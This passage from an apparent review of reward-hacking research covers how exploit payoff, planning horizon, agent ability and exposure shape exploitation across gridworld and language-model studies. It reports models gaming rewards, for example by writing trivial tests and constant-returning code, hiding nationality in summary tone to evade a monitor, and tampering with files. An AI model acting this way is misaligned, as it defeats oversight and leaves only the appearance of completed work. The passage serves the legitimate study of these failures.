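Like tampering, farming left the agents worse off than solving would have. At g = 1/20 the farmers averaged a discounted return of −0.94, and the best solving route earned more in every layout. The farmers kept grasp low while the other two needs climbed almost to their maximum. If an agent did nothing, all three needs would rise to 1, and its undiscounted relief total would be 0.75 − 3 = −2.25. The farmers' totals were between −1.54 and −1.27. Farming was therefore better than doing nothing, which may be why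 the learner settled on it.

This sweep is harder to interpret than the price sweep, which changes the reward only on steps where the agent presses. Raising the growth rate changes the reward on nearly every step, including those on the way to the goal. The lowest return from a shortest solution falls from 1.439 at g = 1/640 to 0.371 at g = 1/20. Farming became more common as repeated pick-ups earned more and solving the task without farming earned less.

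At g = 1/40, across three bonus sizes, none of 60 seeds farmed without advantage normalization, compared with 27 of 60 with it. Metoyer hadn't predicted this, so made it a stated prediction for the next round, in which 0 of 20 seeds farmed without normalization and 9 of 20 farmed with it.

Agents can still learn to farm with normalization off. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for every event, including repeats, the agents in all 20 seeds farmed without normalization. They picked up the key about 297 times per episode and earned 77 points, while the task itself gives at most 1. Normalization seems to matter more for the exploit that doesn't earn more than the task.

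In KeyCorridor, no agent was farming at the end of training at any of three growth rates, and every agent solved the task. Metoyer had predicted that 4 of 20 would farm at g = 1/40 and 12 of 20 at g = 1/20. Earlier in training, the agents had picked up the key repeatedly. The median peak was 8 pick-ups per episode at g = 1/160, 12 at 1/40 and 28 at 1/20, compared with about 6 for agents that received only the task reward. By the end, almost all of them picked it up once or twice. A response curve drawn from the finished agents would therefore be flat at zero, even though repeated pick-ups rose with the growth rate during training.

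### A formula that failed to predict farming

If farming depends on what it pays, a single number that measures the payoff should predict how many seeds farm. Metoyer proposed such a number and called it a temptation index:

E = bonus coefficient × F(g, γ)

The bonus coefficient multiplies all the relief rewards. F is the discounted amount of drive that an agent saves by repeatedly dropping and picking up the key, compared with relieving the need only once. The formula predicts that the growth rate, the discount factor and the bonus size affect farming only through E, so two settings with the same E should produce about the same number of farmers.

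Metoyer tested this with ten seeds at each of six settings.

| Growth | Discount factor | Bonus coefficient | E | Farmers predicted | Farmers observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.764 | 2–8 | 7 |
| 1/40 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.281 | 0–2 | 7 |
| 1/80 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.593 | 1–4 | 0 |
| 1/80 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 0.764 | 2–8 | 0 |
| 1/40 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.382 | 0–1 | 3 |
| 1/20 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.870 | 6–10 | 10 |

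Two settings had the same index, 0.764, but one produced 7 farmers and the other produced none. Changing the discount factor cut the index by almost two thirds but made no difference. The only comparison between settings that matched the prediction changed growth alone, from 1/80 to 1/20.

The index compares the return from farming with the return from relieving the need once, as if the learner weighed the two. Every farmer would have earned more by solving the task, so a formula based on returns unsurprisingly fails to predict who farms. Normalization probably also weakened the effect of the bonus coefficient. Until an agent finds the goal, all its rewards are relief rewards, so normalization cancels the effect of multiplying them by 1.29. In a later round, with normalization on and g = 1/40, coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 2 gave 6, 9 and 12 farmers out of 20. Farming may rise gently with the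 coefficient, but the gap between 6 and 12 could be due to chance.

Metoyer also tested the idea that agents get trapped in farming because they discover it before the goal. If so, starting agents in the goal's room early in training should have cut the number of farmers to at most 4 of 20. Instead, 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 when agents did not start there. There is still no good explanation for why some seeds farm while others solve the task in the same setting.

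### How far to trust these results

The difference between 2 and 71 solved seeds out of 80 is too large to be chance, and the same collapse appeared in a second task. Metoyer reports the results for all 23 hypotheses, of which 14 were supported and 9 were not. The unsupported ones include the temptation index and the prediction that agents would keep tampering at a price of 0.1.

From the third round on, Metoyer wrote the predictions down before training and recorded a digital fingerprint of each file. Readers can check that the published file matches its fingerprint, but they have to trust Metoyer about when it was written. The failed predictions are some evidence that the predictions came first, since someone who had already seen the results would have had little reason to include so many wrong ones.

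The scope is narrow, with one author, two tasks and one learner. The most important untested setting is probably the weight of PPO's entropy bonus. Metoyer kept it at 0.01 throughout, and the tampering agents ended up close to maximum randomness, so a different weight might well change the result. The code also missed door events during the first episode in each of the 16 parallel copies of the environment. This bug can't affect the 0.75 limit, which holds for any sequence of events, but nobody has measured its effect on training.

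Metoyer (2026) fixed the fault in a follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, which tested whether an automated search would find a reward that resists tampering. The search covered rewards with four needs, relieved by new views, pick-ups, drops and changes to a door or box. It used 1,560 training runs to choose how strongly each need counts, how much an event relieves it and how fast the need returns. Metoyer published the plan in a public repository before the search began, so the timing can be verified. The plan predicted that a reset would make learning collapse if pressing it at the start earned a positive reward.

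Under the reward used in the test, pressing at the start earned 0.64, the most relief an episode could bring. On DoorKey, all 20 seeds solved the task without the reset, but only 4 did with it. Average success over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 that agents reached on the task reward alone. With the reset, agents collected 0.637 of the possible 0.640 in relief. In the last tenth of training they pressed on 7.9% of steps, again below the 14.3% expected from random choice. The search had never included a reset, so it could not favour rewards that withstand one.

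The collapse is more credible now that it has recurred with a different reward and corrected code, after a prediction whose date anyone can check. But Metoyer again used PPO with the same settings and ran the tampering test only on DoorKey. Pressing never carried a penalty in the follow-up, so the evidence on how penalties affect tampering still comes from the original four settings.

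## Varying the trap reward, the planning horizon and the agent's ability

Metoyer changed whether tampering was worth learning by penalizing it. An experimenter can also raise the exploit's reward, limit how far ahead the learner adds up rewards, or train a more capable agent.

### A trap worth 4 or 8 points

The gridworld in Singha's *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives an agent 10 points for reaching a goal in the corner opposite its start. Each ordinary step subtracts 0.1 points. Some squares are traps, which add 4 points to the observed reward but lower the performance function. The 6 × 6, 8 × 8 and 10 × 10 grids have one, two and three traps, and their episodes last at most 40, 60 and 80 steps, respectively. In a harder version the trap is worth 8 points, which Singha expects to make it harder to distinguish from the goal.

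Comparing 8 with 10 makes sense only if the agent can collect the trap reward only once, but the visit counts show that it can collect it many times. On the 6 × 6 grid, which has one trap, ordinary Q-learning agents were visiting the trap 16.2 times per episode by the end of training. The most they could manage in a 40-step episode is 18, because the trap is six moves from the start and each further visit takes two moves, one off the trap and one back on.

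Eighteen visits to the trap return 72 − 2.2 = 69.8 points, compared with 9.1 for walking straight to the goal. An agent that saw only its position and learned with the paper's discount factor of 0.95 would do better by looping forever once the trap's reward exceeded about 1 point. The Q-learning agents were therefore close to optimal for the reward they received. Visiting the trap would be optimal even if it gave its reward only once, because it lies on one of the shortest routes to the goal.

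On the 10 × 10 grid, Singha compared several learners over the last 100 episodes of training, with 10 seeds each. DQN is the value-learning algorithm described earlier, and the next three are established methods that make value estimates or policy updates more cautious. The last, Singha's own method, shrinks a reward when five value estimates disagree about it or three simulated human annotators do.

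| Learner | Trap visits in 100 episodes | Mean observed return per episode |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,289.5 | 165.87 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 4,366.6 | 169.03 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 4,301.1 | 166.35 |
| Trust region policy optimization | 4,359.0 | 168.72 |
| Singha's method | 274.0 | 1.23 |

DQN earns 171.58 points from its 43 visits per episode. If each of the other 57 steps in a 100-step episode loses 0.1, the total is 165.87, exactly the reported return. The same calculation gives the other four returns to two decimal places. This means the episodes ran for 100 steps, not the stated 80, and none of the learners, including Singha's, reached the goal.

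Singha's method cuts trap visits by 93.6%, but an agent that never moved would cut them by 100%. The method earned 1.23 points per episode, while walking straight to the goal would have earned 8.3. The traps are also easy to identify because one simulated annotator's ratings are five times as noisy on trap squares as elsewhere.

Singha also reports that the baseline exploits more on larger grids, with 16.2 visits on the smallest and 111 and 141 on the larger two. These counts can't all be in the same unit, so they don't support any conclusion about grid size. The 16.2 must be per episode to fit the observed return of 57.8, but a 60-step episode can't contain 111 visits. If 141 is instead a total for 100 episodes, it is 1.4 visits per episode on a grid where DQN made 43.

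Comparing traps worth 4 and 8 points would show little about how agents respond to the size of the reward, because both values are far above the point where looping becomes the better choice. An agent that visits the trap about 16 times at 4 points can fit in only two more visits at 8. However, if the agent can see how many steps are left, its best strategy changes between the two values. On the 6 × 6 grid, when the trap gives less than 4.95 points, such an agent does best by visiting it 16 times and then finishing at the goal. When the trap gives more, the agent does best by abandoning the goal and making 18 visits, a change that would be hard to notice from the number of visits alone.

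Testing only two trap rewards, even well-chosen ones, can show whether exploitation rose or fell but not how it changed in between. A straight line, a sudden step and an S-curve can all pass through the same two points. To find the shape of the curve on this grid, an experimenter would need to test several trap rewards between 0 and 2, the range in which the best policy for an agent without a clock changes.

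### An exploit that needs foresight

Some exploits yield no reward until many steps after the agent sets them up. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a way to prevent these exploits by limiting how far ahead the learner counts rewards. One of their environments, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. A camera looks along the bottom row, and the episode ends early if it detects a box going into the hole. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so the performance function gives 1 point for the first box and deducts 1 for the second.

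If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in the hole, which is reward tampering. Blocking the camera uses up steps and earns nothing in itself, but it lets the agent gain 1 point for the second box, more than the step penalties of a whole episode.

Suppose the direct plan puts a box in the hole at step 5, while blocking the camera first means that the boxes go in at steps 12 and 18. A planner with a horizon of M adds up only the next M rewards. From the starting position, it compares these totals:

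| Horizon M | Direct plan | Block the camera first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | −0.01M | −0.01M | Neither is better |
| 5 to 11 | 0.95 | −0.01M | Direct |
| 12 to 17 | 0.95 | 1 − 0.01M | Direct |
| 18 or more | 0.95 | 1.82 | Block the camera |

The exploit becomes worthwhile at M = 18, when the second box comes within the horizon. At M = 17, the planner would not block the camera even if the second box were worth 1,000 points, so a payoff sweep would show no exploitation at all. The same sweep at M = 18 would show exploitation at every payoff above about 0.13. Shortening the horizon therefore lowers the exploit's effective payoff without changing any reward. A discount factor has a similar but more gradual effect, and in this example it removes the incentive to block the camera once γ drops below about 0.94.

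A very short horizon also removes the incentive to do the task, as the top row shows. Farquhar and colleagues fix this by adding an approval reward, an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later. In Camera Dropbox, they calculate it from a policy that does the task as intended. An agent that looks only one step ahead can then move towards the hole because each such move earns approval, while moving a box in front of the camera earns none. They call the combination myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA).

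They computed policies exactly for horizons from 1 to 50. At a horizon of 1 the agent didn't block the camera, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but at some horizon it still did so without hacking. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

Hacking rises gradually with the horizon because the results are averaged over many starting positions. The boxes and the agent start in different places, so the horizon at which blocking starts to earn more reward differs from one start to another. For any one start, hacking begins abruptly at that horizon. Imperfect learning isn't the cause of the gradual rise, because these agents plan exactly.

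A variant with four partly transparent boxes supports this explanation. Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of boxes needed to block the camera from one to three. When more boxes were needed, the agents started hacking only at longer horizons, as they should if the exploit's payoff is delayed.

Raising an exploit's reward never makes an optimal agent exploit less, but lengthening an agent's planning horizon can make it do worse, and lengthening it further can make it do better again. The MONA paper gives a three-step example in which a one-step planner earns 91 and a two-step planner earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce these totals. A planner looking one or three steps ahead takes the first path, while one looking two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second. Similarly, a short-sighted agent could set up an exploit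 by accident because the setup happens to be rewarded in the short term.

### From planning to learning

Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks in Camera Dropbox with PPO, in 10 trials each. Ordinary training led to blocking the camera, while MONA led to the intended behaviour. In another test, they started with a network that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. Because this network had already found the hack, the result is good evidence that the short horizon removes the incentive to use it.

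*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the PPO comparison, ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%. The 91.5% must be a share of episodes, not of training runs, because each method had only 10 trials. Heath took these figures from results the MONA team had released, so they confirm what the original runs found but are not an independent replication.

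Heath's own runs lasted only 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath replaced the exact approval with approval from trained classifiers and used horizons of 1 and 4. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, which Heath attributes to too little training. An agent that fails this often may also be unable to carry out a longer plan, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the classifiers made training safe.

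Shortening the planning horizon also reduces exploitation in language models, at least over two steps. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that passes them. The model received a small reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. In ordinary training, the reward for passing code also reinforced the choice of tests, and the model learned to repeat one trivial test ten times and write code that returned a constant. With MONA, only the reward for the tests reinforced the choice of tests. Over ten seeds for each method, the model trained with MONA scored lower on the observed reward than the one trained normally, but better on held-out tests.

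In the other language-model task, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The correct answers depended on the applicant's nationality, but a monitor penalized summaries that mentioned it. A model that didn't use nationality could average a reward of at most 0.4. The model exceeded this under ordinary training by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary, and reached roughly 0.4 under MONA.

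Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded summaries for mentioning nationality. The model still left it out, even though it was clearly learning to exploit something else. The researchers think the model had few chances to learn from this reward because it rarely mentioned nationality even before training.

Approval can bring the exploit back if it depends on results. In one version of the loan task, approval was based on the decisions that a frozen copy of a model made from each summary. The agent learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone so that the frozen model would detect it. The immediate reward now reflected the later one again, which undid the effect of the short horizon. If an overseer played out the whole episode and used the final reward as approval, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

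### Ability and sudden changes

In the best-known study of ability and reward hacking, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of different abilities in four environments: a traffic simulator, a COVID-19 response model, the Atari game *Riverraid* and a blood glucose control simulation. They varied the size of the agent's network, its training time, how finely it could choose its actions and the noise in its observations.

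The observed rewards were nine flawed versions of a true reward. Some gave part of the objective the wrong weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured traffic on only part of the road. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agent's ability increased. In four of those five it fell abruptly, and Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions.

Their main example involves cars merging onto a motorway. The designer wanted short average commutes, but the observed reward was average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, while larger networks stopped it on the slip road, because merging slows down the more numerous cars on the motorway. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute, since the stopped car never reached its destination.

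The break-even payoff explains how a gradual increase in ability can produce a jump like this. In the earlier Camera Dropbox example with the full horizon, suppose the agent makes each move correctly with probability p and any mistake ends the episode. The direct plan needs 5 correct moves to put its box in the hole. The blocking plan needs 12 for the first box and 18 for the second, so it gains more from each improvement in reliability.

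| p | Observed return, direct | Observed return, blocking | Performance function of the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 (direct) or 0.04 (blocking) |
| 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.82 | −0.18 |

The observed return of the better plan rises smoothly down the table. The two plans tie at p = 0.94, and a slightly more reliable agent switches to blocking. The performance function then drops from 0.69 to 0.04. Someone monitoring only the observed reward would see no sign of the switch, because both plans earn the same reward at that point.

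This explains jumps in the best policy, but it doesn't prove that Pan and colleagues' jumps had the same cause. A larger network may also explore differently or train more reliably, so it might find an exploit that a smaller one could have carried out but never found. A gradual change can also look abrupt if the experimenter tests only a few network sizes.

In the MONA paper's programming task, the ordinarily trained model was writing better code after 300 to 400 training steps, but its tests were already narrower than the MONA model's. By about step 500, it was repeating trivial tests and writing wrong solutions that passed them. In the loan task, the ordinarily trained model first learned a simple exploit that worked on an untrained decision-maker, and later a better one that required coordinating its two steps. Both cases support the finding that more training can bring more hacking, although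 the narrowing tests suggest that some of the change is gradual and begins before the hacking is obvious.

Metoyer's results show the opposite effect, because solving the task earned more reward than failing it at every price. The effect of ability therefore depends on the exploit's payoff. A more capable agent has more reason to exploit when that payoff is above the break-even point, but greater ability should reduce exploitation when the payoff is below it, because exploitation is then a sign of incomplete learning.

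The studies differ a lot in how many values they tested and how many times they repeated each one. Only Metoyer's sweep tested more than two exploit costs while holding everything else fixed. The horizon results cover every value from 1 to 50, but they come from exact planning rather than trained agents.

| Study | What it varied | Values and runs | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and colleagues | Drug reward and added length together | Two drug settings, 20 runs each | Similar drug use at both |
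| Metoyer | Price per use of tampering | Four, 20 seeds each | Solved runs jump from 15% to 100% between prices of 0.01 and 0.1 |
| Metoyer | Growth of needs, which raises the reward for farming | Seven, 10 to 40 seeds each | Farming rises from no runs to all runs |
| Singha | Trap reward | Two (4 and 8), 10 seeds per experiment | Visits already near the maximum at 4 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Planning horizon | 1 to 50, calculated exactly; 10 PPO trials each for MONA and ordinary training | Hacking grows with the horizon |
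| Heath | Source of approval, with horizons of 1 and 4 | Short pilot runs | Little hacking, but mostly failed tasks |
| Pan and colleagues | Four measures of ability | Nine flawed rewards in four environments | True reward falls in five cases, abruptly in four |

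## Finding an exploit before its payoff can matter

Until an agent has used an exploit, a payoff of 3 and a payoff of 3,000 produce exactly the same training data.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, work this out for an agent that chooses repeatedly from a few actions. Each policy-gradient update changes the preference for an action in proportion to

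(probability of the action) × (its reward − the average reward)

An action with zero probability is never reinforced, however large its reward. A large reward can make up for a low probability on average, but real learners train on samples, so the reward has no effect until the action happens to occur. How long that takes depends only on the action's probability. Intended behaviour can go unreinforced for the same reason. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that models playing text versions of DeepMind's grids never tried the safe policy, so training could not reinforce it.

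### The odds of stumbling on an exploit

Suppose an exploit needs one particular sequence of six moves, and the agent picks each move at random from four. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences, so the chance is 1 in 4,096 per attempt. The chance of finding the exploit at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/4096)ⁿ

This comes to 22% after 1,000 attempts, 50% after about 2,840 and 91% after 10,000. The payoff doesn't appear in the formula. Each extra move multiplies the average wait by four. After 1,000 attempts, 62% of runs would have found a five-move exploit, but only 6% a seven-move one.

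If every run adopted the six-move exploit as soon as it found it, provided the payoff was above break-even, the response curve after 1,000 attempts would be 0% below break-even and 22% at every payoff above it. An experimenter with 20 seeds would see about four exploiters at each payoff above break-even. Most of the other agents would never have received the exploit's reward, but the experimenter might conclude that they don't care about reward. With the seven-move exploit, there would be about a 30% chance that none of the 20 seeds showed any exploitation.

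Most learners need to find an exploit more than once before they adopt it. Suppose an agent's honest option returns 40 and its estimate of the exploit's return starts at 0. Each use of the exploit moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the true payoff. The agent uses the exploit only by accident until the estimate passes 40, and then switches to it.

| Payoff | Accidental uses needed | Runs exploiting after 1,000 attempts | After 10,000 attempts |
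|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 5 | 0% | 10% |
| 120 | 4 | 0% | 23% |
| 150 | 3 | 0.2% | 44% |
| 250 | 2 | 2.5% | 70% |
| 500 | 1 | 22% | 91% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 22% | 91% |

The break-even payoff is 40, yet practically no run takes an exploit that pays 50. After 10,000 attempts, the share of runs that take the exploit passes 50% only at a payoff of about 210. The share rises because a larger payoff produces a larger update, so fewer accidental uses of the exploit are enough to move the estimate of its value past 40. Any payoff sweep has to rule out this alternative explanation, which here accounts for the whole rise at payoffs above 50.

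### Jumps that look gradual

Every run behind the last column of the table switches abruptly to exploiting once the payoff passes a threshold. A run with three accidental uses of the exploit, for example, exploits at any payoff above about 148 and at none below. The column's average looks like the S-shaped curve of an agent that weighs payoffs and sometimes errs, but it rises smoothly only because some runs had more accidental uses than others.

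Averaging over training time has the same effect. Even if each run adopts a six-move exploit as soon as it finds it, the share of exploiting runs still rises gradually over thousands of attempts. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022, *Slow or sudden*) argue that the gradual learning curves reported for animals in rewarded tasks partly reflect averaging over individuals that learned suddenly at different times. They suggest aligning the animals' curves at the point where each one reaches a set level of performance. Experimenters can similarly align training runs at the first use of the exploit. If the exploit rate jumps immediately afterwards, the gradual average came from runs discovering the exploit at different times. Moore and Kuchibhotla also warn that averaging over long blocks of trials can hide a jump within a single animal, so training logs need to be fine-grained.

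Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration in machine learning in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small language models on addition, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that had mostly learned to handle longer sums and one that had not. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average accuracy and the share of successful runs rose much more smoothly. When a single seed was followed across model sizes, its accuracy could either jump suddenly or follow a straight line.

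A payoff sweep should therefore show the distribution of exploit rates across seeds at each payoff, as well as the average. Clusters near 0% and 100% wouldn't prove that discovery caused the split, because the agents described earlier that act on noisy estimates of the two returns also split this way.

### Separating discovery from payoff

When few runs exploit, the others may not have found the exploit, or they may have found it and not responded to the payoff. The easiest check is to log when each run first uses the exploit and what reward it earns. If no run has used it, the sweep has measured exploration, not the effect of the payoff. If every run has used it hundreds of times and still mostly does the task, failure to find the exploit doesn't explain the result.

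A stronger test would start some early training episodes, perhaps a tenth, one move away from the exploit, then measure the exploit rate from the usual starting square. If discovery was the obstacle, the exploit rate should rise sharply at payoffs above break-even and stay near zero below it. If the learner is insensitive to the payoff, the curve of exploit rate against payoff should hardly change. The measurement has to use the usual start because an agent that begins next to the exploit skips the steps needed to reach it, which raises the exploit's net payoff.

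Where a learner starts can greatly affect what it finds. In *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023), agents that could restart from stored states needed much less experience to solve a hard exploration task. But starting Metoyer's agents in the goal's room barely changed how many of them farmed the key, so late discovery of the goal probably didn't cause the farming.

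The experimenter can also demonstrate the exploit by forcing the right moves in one episode. In the model above, this counts as one accidental use. After 1,000 attempts, the demonstration would raise the share of exploiting runs from 22% to 100% at a payoff of 500, and from 2.5% to 22% at a payoff of 250. At a payoff of 50 it would change nothing, even though the exploit yields more reward than the task. If the agent still doesn't use the exploit after a demonstration, this is therefore weak evidence against the discovery explanation, unless the learner stores the episode and trains on it many times, as DQN can.

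The most informative design trains a set of seeds at every combination of distance and payoff. If discovery is the only obstacle, 1,000 attempts should give exploit rates of nearly 100% for a three-move exploit, 62% for five moves, 22% for six and 6% for seven, at every payoff above break-even. If discovery is no obstacle and only payoff matters, the rates should change with payoff and be the same at all four distances. If an agent must use the exploit by accident several times before learning it, both distance and payoff should affect the rates, and payoff should matter most at distances where a typical run finds the exploit only a few times. Four distances and four payoffs, with 80 seeds per combination, would take 1,280 runs, which is manageable on a small grid.

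A longer route to an exploit usually takes more steps, which can lower its payoff, so an experimenter who varies the distance has to hold the payoff fixed. The Deep Sea environment in Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, does this. The agent moves down one row of an N × N grid at each step, going left or right, and gets 1 point only if it goes right every time. A random agent does so with probability 1 in 2ᴺ. Each move to the right subtracts 0.01/N from the return, so the whole route subtracts 0.01 on a grid of any size. A larger grid therefore makes the reward harder to find, while the undiscounted return from the best policy stays at 0.99. Deep Sea rewards the intended behaviour, but the same layout would work for an exploit.

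*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) found that a plain actor-critic, the family of algorithms that includes A2C, couldn't solve Deep Sea beyond a depth of about 14 within 100,000 episodes. That agrees well with what random exploration would achieve in the same number of episodes, which is to reach the reward about six times at depth 14 and to have only a 9% chance of reaching it at all at depth 20. But the paper's own algorithm, which seeks out states it is uncertain about, solved depth 250 in 99 of 100 seeds within a million episodes. An agent that explores well may therefore exploit more simply because it finds more of the available exploits.

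### Payoff and frequency in language models

A language model's chance of producing an exploit at the start of reinforcement learning depends on its earlier training. Researchers can measure that chance by sampling the model and change it by fine-tuning it on examples.

The rubric-graded experiments described earlier varied only the payoff. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that when the bonus for a shortcut rose from 0.3 to 1.0, models began exploiting a stock phrase at step 70 instead of 133 (47% earlier) and a rigid answer format at step 262 instead of 316 (17% earlier). In two other settings, models never exploited the shortcut, perhaps because they hardly ever produced it, although the researchers didn't test this explanation. Models generally began exploiting shortcuts sooner when those shortcuts tended to appear in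 good answers, probably because training on the real task also made them more common.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) kept the payoff fixed and varied how often models saw the exploit in fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The models work on a number puzzle by editing program files, and earn the same reward whether they pass the test by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to tamper. The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed tampering, before applying reinforcement learning. A higher share generally made tampering start earlier. One model ended up tampering about 80% of the time whatever the share, while the other two levelled off at a lower rate when the share was 5%. Frequency can't fully explain the tampering,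 because another model, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly tampered even after fine-tuning on data that included some.

### Predicting which loophole comes first

Lyu and colleagues measured both factors before training. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems. A second language model, the grader, compared each answer with the correct one and provided the only reward. The exploits were 14 kinds of answer that some graders accepted as correct even though they contained no real mathematics. The performance function was a separate rule-based checker, hidden from the model.

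Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step. It is calculated by multiplying the 256 answers per step by how often the starting model produces an exploit and how often the grader accepts it. In one run, the model produced one exploit in 2.13% of its answers and the grader accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3. The grader accepted another exploit 90% of the time, but the model produced it in only 0.59% of answers, so its exposure was about 1.4. The model learned the first exploit earlier, as its higher exposure predicted, even though the grader accepted it less often.

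Without intervention, only 19 of the model's 174,760 samples fell into any of the 14 kinds of exploit, too few for training to reinforce within 300 steps. The researchers therefore added each kind to the fine-tuning data at one of three doses: 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated the doses across three seeds so that each exploit appeared once at every dose, regardless of how readily the graders accepted it. The 36 main runs used seven graders and included three control runs without planted exploits. The researchers considered an exploit to have taken hold when the share of evaluation answers that used it, were wrong and were accepted by the grader rose by at least 5 percentage points in two successive evaluations.

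Exploitation took hold in 12 of the main runs. Lyu and colleagues later added ten runs and recorded their predictions for them before training. In four of these, a rule blocked one exploit. In the other six, they planted only two exploits, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors.

| Ranking exploits by | Main runs: first exploit named | Blocked exploit | Two planted exploits |
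|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| Grader's acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| Starting frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

The 12 main runs started from only three fine-tuned models, so they are less independent than they look. Each of the six runs with two exploits had its own starting model, which makes those runs more convincing. Their planted exploits also made up only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, compared with about a quarter in the main runs.

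Exploitation also took hold sooner when exposure was higher. The step at which it took hold was roughly proportional to one over exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. The fitted line gives about 138 steps at an exposure of 2 and 67 at an exposure of 4. For the unplanted exploits, whose exposure was below 0.03, it gives more than 10,000 steps, but that is far outside the range of the data. A random agent's wait for its first discovery follows the same inverse rule, but here one success was far from enough. Each exploit that took hold had first produced between 234 and 804 rewarded answers.

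The dose test is less conclusive. If each exploit in each run with the four main graders counts as one case, exploitation took hold in none of 112 cases at the lowest dose, 2 of 112 at the middle dose and 7 of 112 at the highest. The trend is in the expected direction, but its p-value of 0.056 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The test had little power because the nine cases where exploitation took hold involved only four kinds of exploit.

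Lyu and colleagues also divided the maths problems by difficulty. Exploitation took hold only on the hard ones, where, as mentioned earlier, a rewarded exploit gets about 2.6 times the advantage. On easy problems, even exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 did not take hold. Mei and colleagues' formula helps explain this, because it depends on an action's reward relative to the average. Early in training, the vulnerable graders accepted about 20% of all answers to hard problems and about 65% of answers to easy ones. An exploit that a grader accepts half the time is therefore better than average on hard problems, where training should encourage it, and worse than average on easy ones, where training should discourage it.

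The one wrong prediction among the runs with a blocked exploit has a similar explanation. The grader accepted the predicted exploit 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% acceptance rate for all answers. Exposure doesn't include this comparison. A score that included it separated exploited from unexploited kinds slightly better than exposure did, but its prediction for that run was also wrong, with a different exploit ranked first.

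### Which exploit lasts

The first exploit to take hold doesn't always last. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, another exploit took hold later, and in all six the grader accepted the later one more often. Every accepted answer earned the same reward, so the later exploit also had a higher average payoff per use.

The average reward rises as an exploit spreads. Once most answers use an exploit that the grader accepts 61% of the time, the average reward is close to 0.61, so that exploit no longer has much advantage over the average, but one accepted 90% of the time still does. In one run with two planted exploits, the 61% exploit took hold at step 50 and the 90% exploit at step 70. By step 300 the 90% exploit had replaced the other, despite starting with an exposure of only 0.89.

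Mei and colleagues give a three-action example in which the starting probabilities alone determine how long a policy takes to settle on the best action. The actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it comes close to always choosing the best action within 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the push towards the 0.9 action is initially about 4.4 times as strong as the push towards the 1.0 action. The policy moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to leave it. The calculation uses exact averages, so sampling noise does not cause the delay.

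How often the starting policy produces an exploit therefore strongly influences which exploit comes first, while payoff has more influence on which one lasts. Starting frequency alone did not predict the first exploit well in the main runs, so payoff matters early too, but a rare exploit with a high payoff can still appear later than a common one with a lower payoff. An experimenter who stops a sweep soon after the first exploit appears will tend to underestimate the effect of payoff. In one run, the better-accepted exploit took hold 130 steps after the first.

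Longer training helps only if the agent keeps trying the alternative exploit. In another run with the same two exploits, accepted 61% and 90% of the time, the model had stopped producing the 90% exploit by the time that exploit would have had the advantage, so the first one remained.

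## What language-model training can and cannot vary

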